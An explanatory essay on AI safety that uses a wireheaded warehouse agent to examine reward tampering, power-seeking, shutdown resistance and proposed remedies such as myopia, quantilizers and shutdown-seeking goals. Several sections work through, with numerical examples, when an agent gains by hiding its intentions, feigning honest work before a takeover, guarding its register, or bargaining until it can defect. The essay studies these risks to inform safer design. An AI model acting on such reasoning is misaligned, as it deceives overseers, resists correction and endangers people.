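An impatient agent with a bounded reward would still keep acting if it could always make some improvement without giving anything up. An unbounded reward or great patience would make the agent willing to give up more and take bigger gambles, but neither is necessary for it to keep acting.

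The third premise is the hardest to establish because it is a claim about the world and has to remain true. Cohen and Hutter's examples make it plausible that a powerful agent would have a lot to do, but they don't prove that each further action would do more good than harm. Suppose the warehouse agent already has nine backup batteries. A tenth would reduce the risk of losing power by one in a million, but there is a one in ten thousand chance that the arms will short-circuit the register while installing it, so the agent should do without it. If all its other options were like this, it would stop, at least until something changed, such as the technician arriving.

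An agent that only tested the same lock every morning would never stop acting, but it would use very little energy. Showing that the agent would use up everything it could reach therefore takes a stronger premise. *Mild optimization* gives a sufficient condition: for any outcome the agent considers, there is a better one that takes one more erg of energy (a ten-millionth of a joule) to achieve.

Even an agent that met the stronger condition might not burn its energy quickly. If it counts rewards far into the future, it may do better to store most of its energy, because any it uses on defences today won't be available to repair the register in a hundred years. But it would first have to take control of that energy and keep everyone else from using it.

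## What it takes to secure a reward in the physical world

The warehouse agent could store a 1 on a memory chip that fits under a shelf and uses less electricity than a torch. Protecting that number for as long as the agent counts rewards takes far more resources, because the defences also need power, spare parts and protection.

### Threats and defences

The mains supply fails now and then, so the agent installs a battery. The battery lasts a few hours, so the agent adds a generator, which needs fuel deliveries. Solar panels would end the deliveries, but panels and batteries wear out. To replace them without relying on a supplier, the agent would need glass, silicon and a factory, and the factory's machines wear out as well. An agent can ignore most of this chain if it plans only for this week, but not if it counts rewards for decades. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio,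 Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an AI which wants to keep its computer powered and repaired might seek control over "much of human society and economic infrastructure".

Keeping duplicates is an easy way to protect against worn parts. Suppose a chip has a 1% chance of failing on any given day, and the arms replace failed chips overnight. If chips fail independently, the chance that two chips holding the same number both fail on a given day is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that three do is 1 in a million. But a flood in the warehouse would ruin all three, so the agent would do better to keep one in another town. That chip would need its own power supply and lock, and a link to the planner. If the agent counts rewards only while its machine is running, it has to protect the planner in the same way.

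Some accidents take far more effort to guard against than others. A cosmic ray can flip a single bit of memory, which the agent can correct by storing each bit three times and taking the majority value. It can also shield the chip with layers of rock. If each layer stops nine-tenths of the radiation that reaches it, two layers let through a hundredth and three a thousandth, so another layer always helps a little. Deflecting an asteroid requires telescopes, rockets and an industry to build them, though the risk of an impact on any given day is tiny.

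Unlike asteroids, people respond to what the agent does, for instance by cutting the power when it bars the door. The agent could copy itself to other computers, which would make it much harder to switch off, as Bengio and colleagues note. The copies would help only if they protected the original register and not just their own.

Another AI may want the same electricity, perhaps to secure a register of its own. Unlike an asteroid, a rival can respond to the agent's defenses, for example by building a better drill when the agent thickens the roof. The protection the agent needs therefore depends on what the rival has, and each may keep building because the other does. This gives some support to Wei Dai's view that a wireheaded AI would want no other agents to remain except those that shared its aims.

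The agent also has to divide its resources among these threats. The essay *rational agents have universal drives* proposes a "resource balance principle", under which a little more of a resource should add the same expected utility wherever the agent uses it. Suppose the daily risk of losing the register is 0.4 percentage points from power failures and 0.1 from worn parts, and that using x units of resources on either divides that risk by 1 + x. With ten units, the agent should put seven into power and three into parts. This leaves risks of 0.05 and 0.025, and adding a little more to either use would reduce the total risk by the same amount. Putting all ten into power would leave a total risk of about 0.136 instead of 0.075. By the same rule, the agent would leave asteroids until it had dealt with most of the everyday risks, so it would mainly do maintenance at first.

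### The argument that more energy always helps

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would have an incentive to take control of its own reward. In their article about the agent with the camera, which The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter explain that this would endanger people because, if the agent can always use more energy to protect its camera, it competes with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

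The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* says such an agent might eliminate anyone who could remove a photograph from its camera. It would also spend an extraordinary amount of energy protecting its sensors from a comet, however unlikely the impact, leaving people none to grow food.

According to the article in The Decoder, this conclusion assumes that an agent can gain that much power and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in a direct contest.

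Whether an agent could gain that much power depends partly on its "affordances", the term Bengio and colleagues use for the range of actions open to an agent. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. An agent that can only move bolts between bins may be an excellent planner and still have no way to take control of a power station. But limits on an agent's actions can be weaker than they look. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI restricted to the internet. They point out that human hackers achieve a great deal from there, and that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

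The paper's assumption about beating humans applies only "if winning is possible". That depends heavily on the agent's skill, but also on its starting position. The best chess player in the world can't win with a lone king against a king and queen. Bengio and colleagues use chess to make the opposite point, that you can be sure a superhuman program will beat you without being able to predict its moves. That is true when both sides start with the same pieces, but in a contest over energy, people would start with the power stations, the factories and the off switch.

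The claim that more energy always helps is probably right for many natural hazards, as with the layers of rock. It is less obvious for a flaw in the planner's own code. Energy could run more computers to search for the flaw, but they would help only if they could recognise it. The claim is also about energy the agent already holds, and taking energy from somebody else may create new risks.

### Waiting until it is safe to tamper

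An agent still too weak to defend a register after seizing it has a reason to leave it alone for now. Bengio and colleagues compare such an agent to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish. If the cub tried to take the fish out of the trainer's hand, it would probably end up in a stronger cage. Once it has grown into a grizzly and understands its own strength, it can take the fish.

They argue that a reward maximiser would likewise wait until it had a workable plan for taking over, hiding its intentions and gathering power in the meantime. The prospect of tampering later can therefore give an agent a reason to deceive people now, while the scores in its register are still accurate. Writers on AI risk use the term "treacherous turn" for the point at which the agent stops pretending.

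An agent can sometimes gain more by delaying a takeover. With a discount factor of 0.999 per day, honest sorting at 0.8 a day is worth 800 in total, while a perfect reward of 1 a day for ever is worth 1,000. Suppose a takeover today has a 50% chance of securing the perfect reward, and people will permanently shut the agent down if it fails. The attempt is worth only 500, so the agent keeps sorting. But suppose a year of quiet preparation would raise its chances to 90%. The year of sorting is worth about 245 and the later attempt about 625, for a total of about 869, so the best plan is to sort for a year and then take over. During that year, the bins would look the same as if the agent were honest.

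Bengio and colleagues add that the rewards after a takeover could be so much greater that the agent might pursue reward beforehand only as a disguise. That would be an exaggeration in this example, because the year of sorting contributes more than a quarter of the total. With a discount factor of 0.99999, it would contribute about 0.3%, and their description would be nearly accurate.

Waiting is also a poor plan if the managers are about to replace the agent. Suppose they will do so in 30 days. Sorting honestly until then is worth about 24, while a takeover attempt with even a 3% chance of success is worth 30. The agent would do better still by collecting most of the 24 first and attempting the takeover just before the 30 days end. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI that expects to be replaced may act without being certain that its plan will work. Developers could fake a replacement to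 see what the AI does, though Bengio and colleagues advise extreme care and an isolated environment. The test would be less informative if the agent suspected that the replacement was fake.

### Resources as an instrumental goal

These arguments assume that a wide range of plans go better with more energy, matter and computing power. Omohundro (2007) lists efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity as four drives of self-improving systems. Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. An efficiency improvement uses resources once and saves them for as long as the system lasts, so the sooner the agent makes it, the better. Efficiency would let the warehouse agent reach a given level of safety with less energy. But no level of safety satisfies the agent, so it can use whatever it saves to make the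 register safer still.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the informal argument about resources into theorems. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent chooses an action in each region. The actions available there depend on the resources it allocates to the region, which can include machines and techniques as well as energy. These actions may use up resources or produce new ones. When the agent halts, its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states. The agent finds the best possible strategy.

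Suppose the agent doesn't care at all about one region, such as the car park next to the warehouse. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" there as a series of actions that may need resources to start with but use none of them up, and that produce something new at some point. They have in mind projects that pay for themselves, such as solar panels, which take energy to make and later return more. Their main theorem applies if three conditions hold:

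- The agent can carry out the cheap lunch without taking resources that its plans for the other regions need.
- The cheap lunch produces the resources for some plan in the other regions, in time for the agent to use them.
- That plan is better than anything the agent could do in the other regions without additional resources.

In that case, every optimal strategy takes a resource-producing action in the car park. A further theorem covers an agent that does care about the car park. If the car park's state can change the agent's utility by at most 3 and the extra resources add 5 elsewhere, every optimal strategy still takes resources from the car park.

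Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. The agent can burn a cell, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy, and it can use a unit of energy to flip a cell. Its utility is the number of 1s in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a row that reads 000 but not about a row that reads 010. If it leaves the second row alone, it can burn one cell of the first row and use the energy to flip another, for a total of one 1. The optimal agent instead burns all three cells of the second row, which yields enough energy to turn the first row into 111.

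Even if the agent also cared about the second row, the row wouldn't necessarily be safe. The agent would still burn the row's cells or set them to 1, leaving at most one 0. Anyone who lived there and liked the pattern 010 would lose it either way.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their proofs aren't difficult and that their model is simple. Nothing in the model happens by chance, and the agent stands outside the universe, so modelling its death takes an awkward workaround. The model can handle rivals only by assuming that the agent has some general way to predict the results of its actions in their regions. To apply the theorem to wireheading, one can let the value of the region with the register stand for the probability that the register survives. The theorem then implies that the agent should take over the car park if solar panels there would replace the resources used to install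 them and their power would allow a better defence. It doesn't establish that the panels would meet these conditions, and they might not if the owner would call the police and the warehouse would lose its power as a result.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that in a range of reasonable situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. For example, an agent might be able to either let people switch it off or stay on and reach one of three other endings. If each of the four endings gets a reward at random, being switched off is best only one time in four, and the optimal agent stays on the other three times.

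Turner extends the results to many decision procedures that don't find the best policy, as long as changing their parameters can redirect them towards different goals. The proportion of parameter settings that lead an agent to seek power rises with the amount of power at stake. Separately from the proofs, Turner predicts that most possible objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. This prediction depends on what the real world is like.

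Results about most reward functions are most useful when an agent's goal is unknown. The warehouse agent's goal is to read a 1, and a machine that is off reads nothing, so it has a reason to stay on whatever other agents would do. It has less reason to keep its options open, because all futures in which the register always reads 1 are equally good for it. Another option is worth having only if it makes those futures more likely. Turner's results therefore support the claim that the agent would resist shutdown more strongly than the claim that it would take everything.

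### Would the returns run out?

The reasoning that justifies seizing one car park has to hold again after each acquisition to justify seizing all the energy on Earth. Each further step is probably harder to justify, because the first fence around the server room keeps out most intruders, so a tenth would stop hardly any more.

Diminishing returns alone won't stop an agent that loses no utility by making an effort. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adds that getting more resources may also become easier. Once an agent can build a self-copying spacecraft, it could gradually colonise a large part of the observable universe by launching just one. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos to build stronger defences and run computers that look for better plans. Bostrom thinks this could go on indefinitely, even with steeply declining returns.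 The same reasoning applies to an AI that cares only about a register.

Bostrom argues that a discount factor doesn't rule out launching probes to gather resources, even though most of the resources would arrive very late. If a probe is launched far in the future, discounting shrinks what the agent gives up by the same factor as what it gains, apart from a constant. That constant could matter, because it includes the delay between launching a probe and getting anything back. With a daily discount factor of 0.999, a return that arrives after ten years counts for about 2.6% as much as one today. If the probe uses material that could protect the register now, its return has to be worth about 39 times as much as that protection. A very patient agent, or one with plenty of spare material, might launch it anyway, but a less patient agent with little to spare could reasonably keep the material at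 home.

### Would expansion create new threats?

Covering the car park next to the warehouse in solar panels would attract attention. Each outpost also gives rivals another place to break in, and the machines running it could malfunction or start to pursue other goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that resources are never detrimental, which looks doubtful here.

Bostrom mentions a similar worry about an AI that has no serious rivals but isn't sure it will remain stable. It might avoid technologies that could threaten it from within, as a world government might avoid inventing things that would help rebels. Self-copying spacecraft seem a good example of such a technology, because they would copy themselves thousands of times, many light years from anyone who could correct them.

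The best reply is that these dangers apply only to some ways of expanding. The agent could build machines too simple to have their own goals, or delay building solar panels until nobody was left who could object. This reply is more convincing for expansion on Earth than for expansion to other stars. A signal can go round the planet in a fraction of a second, so a single planner could closely monitor every power station, but news from even the nearest star would take years to arrive. The fear of losing control might therefore keep the agent from colonising the galaxy, but it would do little to protect people on Earth.

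Bostrom notes that an agent that starts late may find that rivals have already secured the resources within reach. He also says that nobody fully understands the strategic position of an AI that is unsure whether other powerful AIs exist.

### Would it be safer to hide?

The agent could put its planner and register in a small sealed box somewhere remote, with a long-lasting power source, and avoid provoking anyone. Omohundro's 2007 paper lists hiding resources among the defensive strategies that self-preservation leads to. A hidden box would use very little energy, and a takeover would be worth the risk only if it offered a substantial improvement over hiding.

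How substantial this is depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose the hidden register has a hazard rate of 0.01% a day, a successful takeover would remove the hazard, and a failed one would leave the agent with nothing.

| Daily discount factor | Value of hiding | Value of a successful takeover | Chance of success above which takeover is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 909 | 1,000 | about 91% |
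| 0.99999 | 9,091 | 100,000 | about 9% |

For the less patient agent, hiding is a serious alternative to a takeover. The more patient agent would attempt a takeover even with fairly poor odds of success, because it values reward many years ahead, and the register would almost certainly be destroyed in that time even if the daily risk were only one in ten thousand.

Hiding doesn't rule out a takeover attempt, since the agent could hide one copy of itself and attempt a takeover with another. If people defeated the second copy without finding the first, the agent would have lost little. But the attempt might start a search, so the agent would have to estimate how thorough that search would be. Hiding also has its own risks, because a box that does nothing can't replace its worn parts or move out of the way of a flood. The agent could send helpers to do this, but each visit might reveal the location.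 Hiding seems most attractive to a weak or impatient agent, while for a patient agent that is growing stronger it may just be a way of waiting.

### Would it be cheaper to bargain?

People already run power stations and chip factories, so they could offer the warehouse agent reliable electricity and spare parts, and promise to leave its register at 1, if it kept sorting parts. This would spare both sides a fight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Waser and Hall, who expect powerful AIs to behave ethically because cooperation and trade help with almost any goal.

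In their model, the agent trades only while trading brings in more than force or any other method would. Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people and AIs, and expect an AI to keep a deal only until it can take over. Agreements between humans tend to last when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, as with two countries that both have nuclear weapons. A predator that hunted its prey to extinction would starve, but an invasive species can do very well without the native species it displaces.

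People could bargain with the agent while it still depends on them. Bengio and colleagues say that an AI without good robots would need human labour, though it might get what it wanted by paying people, influencing leaders or hacking infrastructure. A fair deal could be the easiest of these options. But each improvement in robotics would weaken people's bargaining position, and the agent could use what it gained from the deal to stop needing them sooner.

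Bostrom points out that an agent could also make its promises more credible by adopting a final goal of keeping its earlier commitments and letting others verify the change. A reward maximiser would accept this change if it expected the deal to bring more reward than its other options. People would then need to read the agent's goals reliably, including any it had tried to hide. The agent would need some assurance too, because people might promise to leave the register alone and then elect a government that wanted it reset.

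Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the agent might not leave people alone even though there is much more energy elsewhere. They attribute the opposite view to Frank Tipler. An agent can mine the asteroids and strip the Earth as well, so its decision depends on whether the Earth's resources are worth the effort of taking them. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, roughly the output of a 100-watt bulb left on all day and night, and that the plants and other living matter on it hold about 100 million joules more. They find it implausible that this energy would not be worth taking.

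An agent that has already defeated all resistance would probably take the energy from sunlight, since it could do so at little risk. If an agent still faces resistance, attacking people might hurt it more than the sunlight would help. But leaving people alone is also risky, because people who have built one such agent may be able to build another.

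## Designs that might let the agent stop

An agent that has seized its reward register keeps guarding it only if it seeks the best plan it can find, still has reward to lose, and can do something that raises its expected reward on balance. Designers have tried to make each condition fail. Most were worried about powerful AI in general rather than wireheading. The warehouse agent is still a good test of their designs, because guarding its reward is all it has left to do.

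### Short horizons

A myopic agent counts only rewards in the near future. In the extreme case, it chooses each action for the next reward alone. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world for the sake of the next hour's reward. If the hour ends at a fixed time, the agent also has no more reward to protect after that, like the agent that counted rewards only until Friday.

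But something has to tell the agent that the hour is over. Cohen points out that if the signal comes from a clock, the agent could break the clock so that the signal never comes. The designers then have to ask how long it would take to break the clock rather than how long it would take to conquer the world. With the clock broken, the warehouse agent would have years of readings ahead of it and would again have reason to bar the door. A planner that adds up only the first sixty readings, whatever the clock shows, would be harder to get around.

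Cohen's more cautious version seals the agent in a room with a human operator. The operator asks questions, reads the answers on a screen and gives rewards, and the agent counts only the rewards it receives before the operator leaves. If a detector finds that information might be leaking out, the session ends early. The agent could still manipulate the operator into rewarding bad answers, but it has no reason to make the operator do anything after leaving. Ignoring rewards from later sessions doesn't stop the agent from learning from all the earlier ones. The designer would want to fix the number of rewards per session, because otherwise the agent might gain by keeping the operator in the room.

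Developers can also apply the idea during training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes training in which no update depends on outcomes beyond a limited time, so the agent gets no credit for an early step whose benefit comes after that. For example, an agent that writes the tests for a program and then the program itself could make the second job easier by writing weak tests. According to the same paper, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) combined this kind of training with an overseer's approval or disapproval, and avoided multi-step reward hacking in a similar task.

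That result concerns how an agent learns, but the agent's preferences may change after training. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* warns that myopic preferences could give way to longer-term ones over a long deployment, which would again give the agent reasons to seek power.

### Satisficing

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of an agent that values each paperclip equally and has a target of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, its expected number is 9, which meets the target, so it doesn't build more or recount the ones it has. A warehouse agent with a target of 95 out of a possible 100 could overwrite its register, estimate its expected total at 96, and leave the door unlocked.

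The target has to apply to the expected value. If the designers instead count every total above nine paperclips as nine, they have built a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and it will keep raising the probability that there are at least nine. One of Armstrong's readers noticed an odd consequence of applying the target to the expected value: the agent would be content with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10, which is above the target.

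Armstrong mainly worries that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser. A satisficer sometimes settles for less than the best decision, so handing its decisions to a maximiser yields at least as much expected utility. If the target takes a complicated plan to reach, and the agent can easily rewrite its own code, rewriting itself is the easier way to reach it.

Another reader gave a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected prize is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she rewrote herself as a maximiser before the toss, she would hold out for the 10, and her expected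 prize would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it. An agent that could commit to a whole strategy in advance wouldn't need to rewrite itself, but Armstrong replied that such an agent would already be behaving like a maximiser.

A satisficer already above its target, like the warehouse agent with its 96, has no reason to change, as several readers objected, but it has no reason not to change either. The rule requires only that a plan be good enough, and both checking the lock each night and seizing the local power station might keep the expected total above 95. A maximiser rarely faces an exact tie in the real world, but a satisficer faces one whenever two plans both reach the target, so its behaviour depends heavily on how its software chooses between them. One commenter thought the most likely problem was that a satisficer would build a maximising helper to gather resources, be satisfied with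 that, and leave the helper running unsupervised.

The agent also resumes work if its forecast gets worse. If it learns that the technician is coming, its expected total might drop to 60, and it would have to act until the figure was back above 95. Designers could require that the expected total never fall below the target again. Armstrong answered that such an AI would "simply blind itself or turn itself off" once it reached the target, because it could then receive no bad news. A wireheaded agent that did this would really stop, though if it had not yet reached the target, it might build up its defences first.

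*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a related design, in which agents try to make the expected value of some variable equal a given number rather than exceed a minimum. If the warehouse agent's target is 95 and a better lock would raise its expected total to 98, the agent has a reason to leave the lock alone, because 98 misses the target. It still has to respond whenever its forecast drifts from 95, and a drastic plan can meet the target as exactly as a modest one.

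### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposes an agent, called a q-quantilizer, that picks at random among good actions a person might plausibly have chosen. It uses a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each action, such as the probability that a human in the agent's position would take it. The q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one of these at random, weighted by the base distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the human, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions the human might take.

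The quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the human to take any given action. For any kind of harm that the utility function fails to measure, the quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the human's, provided that no action's harm is negative. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the bound as 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

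Suppose a warehouse supervisor is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, one of which would start a fire that does 1,000 units of damage. The supervisor's expected damage is 1. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the best 100 plans, so its expected damage is 10 if the fire plan is among them and 0 otherwise. If the fire plan scores highest, a maximiser will choose it and do 1,000 units of damage. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten, from which a random pick is very likely safe.

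Taylor also proved that this trade-off is the best available under certain assumptions. *When to use quantilization* explains that if designers limit how much more often an agent may take any action than the human would, quantilizing gives the highest expected utility within that limit. Subtracting a penalty for unusual actions and then maximising does not give the same protection, because the agent tends to settle on one action, and that action might cause all the hidden damage.

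A quantilizer would probably not stop guarding its register altogether. It would rank the things a human might do by how well they protect the register, then do something near the top, such as testing the lock or ordering a battery. It would be very unlikely to build rockets to deflect asteroids, because hardly any human caretaker would try that. For the same reason, it would be very unlikely to build a maximiser to do the job, which is how MIRI's summary answers the worry about helpers. If all actions tied, the version of the rule in Turner's thesis would give each action the same probability as the base distribution does, and the agent would behave like an ordinary human caretaker.

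The protection weakens when the agent makes many choices. Suppose a plan to take over the power supply has three steps, and a human would take each with probability 1/100, completing the plan one time in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each step separately could take each with probability 1/10 and complete the plan one time in a thousand. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

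Another difficulty is that someone has to supply a trustworthy base distribution. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says that a one-in-a-trillion quantilizer would be very useful and still unlikely to take over the world if it had an exact model of human behaviour. A realistic model, however, will be unsure what a human would do in a new situation, and may give strange actions a probability of one in a million because it can't rule them out. The highest-scoring of these actions fills the top trillionth, so the agent picks it with certainty and becomes a maximiser. Cohen suggests a model that gives probability only to actions it is confident a human would take, and otherwise asks for more demonstrations.

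Taylor's bound also assumes that the effects left out of the utility function can only be harmful. If they can also be enormously good, *When to use quantilization* shows that only pure imitation has any guarantee. For example, a supervisor may inspect the sprinklers every month, which doesn't improve the register but occasionally saves the building. A quantilizer could drop the inspections because they never rank in the top tenth.

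Quantilizers have also been proposed for agents with false rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open the question of when such an agent could set its own threshold for an acceptable reward. In the warehouse, honest sorting averages 0.8, so an agent that set its threshold at 0.99 might have little to choose from except ways of forging the score.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers, which choose at random among good plans, in its analysis, so choosing this way doesn't settle whether an agent seeks power. Weaker optimisation also makes agents less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that the loss of performance is likely to be significant, because the restriction applies to all of the agent's planning, and that the method is unlikely to be cost-effective.

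### Penalties for impact and resource use

Instead of limiting how hard the agent searches, designers can make each further precaution lower its utility. A resource penalty subtracts utility for every unit of energy or material the agent uses, and the earlier calculations showed that it may stop the agent early or hardly at all. An impact penalty subtracts utility for every change the agent makes to the world, usually measured against what would have happened otherwise.

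An impact penalty needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the penalty's effect. Suppose the technician will reset the register unless the agent keeps her out. If the agent compares each plan with what would happen if it did nothing, keeping her out counts as an impact. But if it compares each plan with the warehouse as it is today, her visit counts as an impact, and the agent could lower its penalty by locking the door, which is what the designers wanted to prevent.

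The agent may also find actions that the penalty doesn't cover. A meter on the agent's own power line wouldn't measure the energy used by a helper on another machine. And the penalty restrains a wirehead only if the planner subtracts it when comparing plans. If the reward program instead subtracts it before writing the score to the register, the agent can escape the penalty by overwriting the register.

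Taylor suggested combining a limit on impact with quantilization. In "targeted-impact" quantilization, the agent must have a low impact only within a domain the designers specify, so they would have to know in advance which parts of the world to include.

### Agents that want to be shut down

Developers could make shutdown an AI's goal instead of a threat to it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, call this "beneficial goal misalignment" because the AI's goal is deliberately different from ours. Their earlier draft, *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, proposes AIs whose only final goal is being shut down. It claims that developers could implement this goal through reinforcement learning, and that the goal avoids some dangerous instrumental goals and creates trip wires. If an AI unexpectedly manages to switch itself off, its developers learn that it has a capability they hadn't known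 about.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that an AI that switches itself off at once is fairly safe but not very useful. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) answers that shutdown need not be easy to reach. Developers could give the AI a second goal to pursue if it fails at the first, or promise to shut it down once it has done a reasonable job. A weak AI then does the work because it has no better option, while one powerful enough to break through the safeguards uses that power to switch itself off.

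Conitzer also worries that the AI might first create other powerful AI systems, for example to make sure that it really did shut down. This risk depends heavily on the AI's exact goal. An AI that wants only to be shut down once won't mind if someone restarts it next week, but one that wants to stay off has the same problem as a wirehead that wants to keep its reading at 1.

Suppose an AI values each day it spends switched off at 1, with a daily discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% daily risk that someone restarts it for good. Switching off now is worth about 50. Spending a week building a guardian that removes the risk, and then switching off, is worth 0.99⁷ × 100, or about 93. The AI would therefore build the guardian, which would keep running after the AI had stopped.

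An AI that wants to be shut down but can't reach its own switch might frighten or harm people until they shut it down. Soares and colleagues raised this problem of manipulation in 2015, and Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome it. Developers could promise to shut the AI down as soon as it made a credible threat, which would remove its reason to carry the threat out. But a threat would then be the quickest way to get shut down, so the AI might never do any work.

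Training might also give the agent a slightly different goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that comes to value steps towards shutdown for their own sake. If each step towards the switch is worth 0.1 and stepping back carries no penalty, pacing back and forth earns 1 every twenty steps for as long as the agent stays on. The agent would therefore resist shutdown so that it could keep pacing.

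A more natural aim might be an agent that doesn't care whether it is on or off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. A small change can end an agent's indifference. If the warehouse agent values being off and sorting parts at 80 each, it has no preference between them. A better label printer that raises the value of sorting to 80.1 gives it a reason to protect its power supply, and a damaged arm that lowers the value to 79.9 gives it a reason to press the button.

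### Giving the agent what it wants

Developers might avoid fighting the agent for control of the register by letting it have its 1. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends this for wants that take few resources to satisfy. It compares them to hunger, which is harmless in someone who can get food honestly but may drive a starving person to steal. As in the takeover example, the developers give the AI what it wants unless they catch it undermining them, so it would risk a lot for a small gain by rebelling.

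To decide how much to offer the AI, developers would have it choose between a guaranteed outcome, such as a reward or a sum of money, and a gamble. The gamble gives a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive thing the AI wants most and a 1% chance of some neutral outcome. They would adjust the guaranteed outcome until the AI is roughly indifferent, and repeat this for different kinds of task.

The method works best if the AI wants something separate on each task, such as a high score on it. It works much less well if the AI wants its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stored permanently, because the developers can't honestly repeat that offer while varying what the AI gets. Some wants are hard to satisfy with any method. For example, an AI may want influence over the models that do a company's most important work, or may value reward only because it leads to long-term power.

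A small trial showed how hard it is to find out what an AI wants. The post's author explained the plan to the language model Claude 4.6 Opus and offered it a choice between a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and a 90% chance of something else it wanted. Claude chose the donation in one conversation and declined to choose in the other. In both, it denied having hidden preferences of this kind. The guaranteed option in the first conversation was accidentally no worse than the gamble, so the choice is weak evidence. A model might also deny wanting reward because it expected developers to disapprove.

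Satisfying one of an AI's desires can give its other desires more influence. If an AI mostly seeks reward but also has a small desire for power, satisfying its desire for reward leaves the desire for power to guide its behavior, apart from its continuing fear of losing the reward it was given. The AI might also stop trying hard, since a tenth attempt at a difficult bug would bring little additional reward. Developers could train it to work harder, but the training might also teach it not to be content with the reward it was given.

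### A motive designed to be satisfied

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* goes further and proposes building in a desire to score well on the current task, according to a scoring function the developers have chosen. A spillway is a channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. Training with flawed rewards tends to reinforce some bad motive, and the hope is that it will reinforce this prepared one instead.

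The score is whatever the scoring function returns for the agent's answer, not a number stored anywhere. The post compares it to the grade a student's work earns under a rubric, which stays the same even if the teacher loses the gradebook. An agent with this motive gains nothing by writing a 1 into a register, just as the student gains nothing by altering the gradebook. During training, the agent may still exploit a bad scoring function. In deployment, the developers set the function to return 1 for any answer, so every action scores the same and the agent acts on its other motives.

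An agent with a constant score would have no reason to guard it, but only if it believed the developers when they said the score was constant. If it saw a 0.1% chance that they were lying, a strict maximiser would still cheat on the task to raise its expected score. Redwood Research therefore wants the motive to include credulity about what developers say, as well as stability over time. The agent's other motives also have to be strong enough to guide its actions when the score is constant. These motives make the design less demanding than it would be for a pure reward maximiser, because an agent that sincerely wants to help has a reason not to cheat for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a higher score.

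Training could go wrong in several ways. The desire for a high score might replace the helpful motives, since that desire alone is enough to earn full reward. The model might learn to cheat by reflex, in which case a guaranteed score would change nothing. It might also associate its new skills with seeking a score, and be unable to use them once it is satisfied. Redwood Research says experiments are under way but has not reported results, so it is not yet known whether training can produce such a motive.

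### Rewards from far away

Both proposals assume that the developers control whether the AI gets what it wants. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* lists "remotely-influenceable motivations" among those that are hard to satisfy, because developers have little control over distant places and the future. Suppose an AI cares about the final value of its recorded reward. The developers can enter a 1 today, but someone who takes over the records in fifty years could change it to a 0, or promise to restore the 1 for AIs that helped them gain power. The AI would then have a reason to serve whoever it expects to control the records last.

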